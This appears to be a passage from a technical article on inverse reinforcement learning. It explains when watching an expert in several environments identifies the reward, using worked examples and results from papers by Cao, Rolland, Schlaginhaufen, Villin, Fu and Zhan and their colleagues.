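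The learner also has to use the difference the expert believes in. If the expert thinks slips in both corridors are half as common as they really are, a learner that uses the true difference of 20 points infers a penalty of 2.

A third corridor would add little, because the value of the short way falls linearly as the slip probability rises, and any number of corridors reveals only the line's height and slope. If the learner doesn't know the goal's value either, a goal worth 0.4, a pit worth −5.6 and p = 0.1 fit every corridor as well as the true values do, so it needs one of the three numbers from another source. If it knows the slip probabilities, two corridors are enough to find the values of both the goal and the pit. For example, a goal worth 0 and a pit worth −1 fit the first corridor, but the second rules them out because they predict a value of −0.4 there instead of −1.4.

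The third corridor can act as a check, because the three values should lie on a line. They won't if the learner has misjudged only one of the differences, but they still will if it has halved them all, so the check can't detect that error.

### When two environments identify the reward

Cao and colleagues proved a general version for a learner that knows both sets of dynamics and allows any reward r(s,a). Suppose an MCE expert with one reward follows policy π₁ under dynamics T₁ and policy π₂ under T₂. Inverting the soft Bellman equations gives an expression for the reward in each environment, and the two must be equal:

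log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')

The learner knows everything here except the value functions v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, it has n × k linear equations for 2n unknowns. At least one degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions and changes neither policy. If that is the only one, the learner can solve for the value functions and compute the reward from them, up to a constant.

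Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing, but they don't give an easy way to check for this property. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the definition into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and prove that two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1.

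The second environment helps because potential shaping written into r(s,a) averages the potential over next states, so it cancels only under the dynamics used to compute that average. The button lights a lamp with probability 0.80 and otherwise sounds a buzzer. If the lamp has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0, then, ignoring discounting, the shaped reward for pressing is 8 higher, which exactly offsets the lower value of reaching the lamp. If rewiring lowers the probability of lighting the lamp to 0.30, only 3 of those 8 units are offset. The shaped reward then overvalues pressing by 5, and the expert's behaviour with the rewired button rules it out.

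Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the case where no reward satisfies both sets of equations. With more than two actions there are more equations than unknowns, so the equations may have no solution if the transition model is wrong. The learner could then detect a mistake, which is never possible with a single environment and an unrestricted reward. It is also impossible in the corridor, which has two equations for two unknowns.

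Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it held every time. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, one where moves went to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time and one where they did so 20 per cent of the time. They recovered the reward up to a constant from the exact policies in the two grids. Two experts with different discount factors on the same grid were also enough to recover it, because they weigh future rewards differently.

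### What no number of environments reveals

Some parts of a reward can't affect any choice. Suppose a farmer gets an extra 5 units of reward on every sunny day. The farmer can't change the weather, so the bonus doesn't influence the farmer's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, the reward can't be identified from any number of experts.

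A machine may not need the part of the reward that the experts' behavior leaves undetermined. As long as it can't control the weather either, it will act correctly whatever reward it assigns to sunny days. Rolland and colleagues therefore consider a weaker requirement, that every reward that explains the observed experts also produces the best policy in a particular new environment. They prove that this holds if and only if observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further, and they give a rank test for this too.

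In their windy grid, the wind pushes the agent one square in a random direction at each step, and the wind's direction is part of the state. The reward remained ambiguous however many experts they used, but with four experts in different wind conditions, any reward compatible with the experts' behavior gave the best policy under a new distribution of winds.

Rolland and colleagues found the same in a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. Two versions of the model with different volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, but full identification required rank 799. The rewards compatible with both versions still predicted the firm's behaviour at a much higher volatility. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), the two versions identified the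 weights exactly.

### Environments that are nearly alike

These results assume that the learner knows each policy exactly. With a finite number of observations, it matters how different the environments are.

In principle, the learner can identify the pit penalty whether the two corridors' slip probabilities differ by 20 points or by 2, but its estimate is much less accurate with the smaller difference. If it watches 1,000 walks in each corridor, the typical error is about 0.6 when the difference is 20 points and about 4.8, almost as large as the penalty, when it is 2 points. The learner needs about 70 times as many walks to be as accurate with the smaller difference. Mistakes about the difference also matter more when it is small. Misjudging 20 points as 19 changes the inferred penalty from 5 to 5.3, while misjudging 2 points as 1 changes it to 11.

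Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example in which the rank condition holds but the learner can easily infer the exact opposite of the true reward. The example can be pictured as two rooms, a warm one where an agent earns 1 per step and a cold one where it earns nothing. In the first environment, the agent has a 75 per cent chance of being in the cold room next, whatever it does. In the second, the chance is 25 per cent, except that one action in the cold room raises it by a small amount β.

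The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, the expert takes that action 49.8 per cent of the time, and an expert who hated the warm room would take it 50.2 per cent of the time. A learner would need tens of thousands of observations to tell the two experts apart.

Now put a machine with the reversed reward in a third environment, where it can stay in the cold room or move permanently to the warm one. An MCE agent with the true reward leaves the cold room with probability 79 per cent at each step, and the machine leaves with probability 4 per cent. If it is equally likely to start in either room, it loses an average of 4.81. (The transition law printed in the example would give a loss of about 1.1, but the reported figure matches the environment described here.)

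Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that don't affect behaviour form a subspace of the space of all rewards. The subspaces for two environments always share the constant rewards. Apart from those, a smaller angle between the subspaces means that some other change comes closer to leaving behaviour unchanged in both environments. In the example, the angle is 0.4 degrees when β is 0.01 and 36 degrees when β is 0.75.

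Two experts are provably enough to learn a reward that works well under any dynamics, provided that the angles between the experts' dynamics are large enough. The less accurately the reward explains the experts, the larger these angles must be. A single expert can be enough if the new dynamics are close to those under which the expert was observed.

Uncertainty about the dynamics causes a similar problem for the rank test, because a tiny error in a transition matrix can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safer version that uses the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from having lower rank. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this value must exceed about 2.5 times the largest error in the transition matrices. Passing the test shows that the true dynamics would identify the reward, but not that the reward inferred from the estimated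 dynamics is accurate.

### Choosing where to watch

If some environments are more informative than others, the learner should choose where to observe the expert. A robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or weight of an object, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration, before it is given, from a fixed list of known dynamics.

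Their method measures how strongly the expert's policy under each set of dynamics would respond to a change in the reward. The corridor shows why this matters. At a slip probability of 0.05, falls are so rare that the pit penalty barely affects the expert's choice, and each walk gives about a thirtieth as much information about the penalty as a walk at 0.40. At 0.80 the information is less than half of what it is at 0.40, because the expert almost always takes the detour. The best corridor depends on the penalty itself, so the learner needs a rough estimate before it can choose well. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

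1. Observe the expert under each of the available dynamics in turn, for a set number of rounds.
2. Fit a reward to all the demonstrations so far.
3. For each of the available dynamics, use this reward to calculate how much a demonstration there would add to what the learner already knows.
4. Request the next demonstration where it would add the most, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the largest loss under any of the listed dynamics shrinks in proportion to 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The length of the list affects only how long the first phase has to be. For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term for the parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this term.

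The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose from 10 sets of dynamics and saw one trajectory per round for 100 rounds. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new sets of dynamics. In the uniform lists of dynamics, rewards transferred about equally badly between every pair, while the uneven lists included some near-duplicates and some isolated dynamics.

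| Method | Uniform list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments actively made little difference when all of them were about equally useful. It helped more on the uneven lists, where observing each of the dynamics in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the last two rows, the reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than the copied actions, even though the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it transfers better than a policy.

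The version without a first phase did best, although the guarantee requires that phase. Villin and colleagues conclude that their theory is too cautious. They also couldn't compute how long the first phase needed to be, so they set it to a third of the rounds.

In another test, the list had 100 small mazes with three possible goals. Active choice from the start took 20 demonstrations to do as well as observing each maze in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An MCE expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are all equally good.

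The guarantee assumes that the expert plans with the same dynamics as the learner. If the learner is wrong about how the environments differ, choosing the most informative environments doesn't correct the mistake, as in the two corridors.

### Restricting the reward instead

A learner with only one environment can restrict the form of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with AIRL, a form of adversarial imitation. The discriminator, which tells the expert's moves from the learner's, scores a move from s to s' by

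f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The learner's policy receives this score minus the log probability of the action it chose. The function g is a state-only reward, and h accounts for any potential-based shaping. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics. They prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert in one suitable environment is disentangled, and a reward that depends on anything besides the state cannot be disentangled. *f-IRL* (2020) applies the same argument to a method that matches state occupancies.

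In a suitable environment, all the states are linked. Two states are linked if there is some state from which the agent can reach either one in a single step, or if a chain of such links connects them. On the three-square path, the agent can stay at Start or go to Middle, and can stay at Middle or go to End, so all three are linked. The condition fails for an agent that has to alternate between upstairs and downstairs rooms. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to every upstairs reward and subtracting 1 from every downstairs reward leaves its behaviour unchanged.

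Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues don't say exactly what the condition requires of the actions. An agent with only one action reveals nothing through its behaviour, even if all the states are linked. They prove that linked states are enough when the dynamics are deterministic. When outcomes are random, linked states are also enough if the agent has as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. The original lamp and buzzer fail this test, because only one action leads to either of them.

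AIRL has a more serious problem with random outcomes, because its score depends on the single next state that occurred. In the corridor, the expert and the learner are equally likely to fall on the ice once they have chosen the short way, so a fall is no evidence about which of them was walking. With unlimited data, a perfect discriminator gives the short way a score of ln 0.33 ≈ −1.1 whether the walk ends at the goal or in the pit. The score depends on the outcome only through h(s'), so h has to be the same for both, and AIRL infers that the pit is as good as the goal.

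*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, by Zhan, Wang and colleagues, addresses this by replacing h(s') with its average under a learned transition model T̂. The score then depends on the action and no longer on which next state happened to follow it, so the true values of the goal and the pit fit the expert's choices.

Because this method lets the reward depend on the action as well as the state, Fu and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies, and many other values for the goal and the pit fit equally well. The bound on the error in the reward grows in proportion to the number of states, so it places no limit on the error for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

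Zhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated MuJoCo robots with random noise in their dynamics. The table shows the average best scores with 10 expert trajectories. GAIL and DAC are two other adversarial methods.

| Robot | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Transition-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
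| Walker2D | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |

The new method used a tenth as many steps in the environment as GAIL and AIRL. With 1,000 expert trajectories, DAC matched the new method on Walker2D. On HalfCheetah without noise, the new method scored 6,510 and DAC scored 10,102. Zhan and colleagues attribute the new method's lower score to errors in the learned model.

They also tested the new method on two Atari games in which the console sometimes repeats the player's previous action. In Space Invaders, the new method scored 323, compared with 148 for a version of AIRL for images and 446 for the expert. In BattleZone, it scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for the same version of AIRL and 22,300 for the expert.

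It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from better rewards. The method also uses T̂ to generate extra training data for the policy, and when Zhan and colleagues tested the two components separately, both contributed. They also scored each policy in the environment it had trained in, where errors in the reward and the transition model can cancel.
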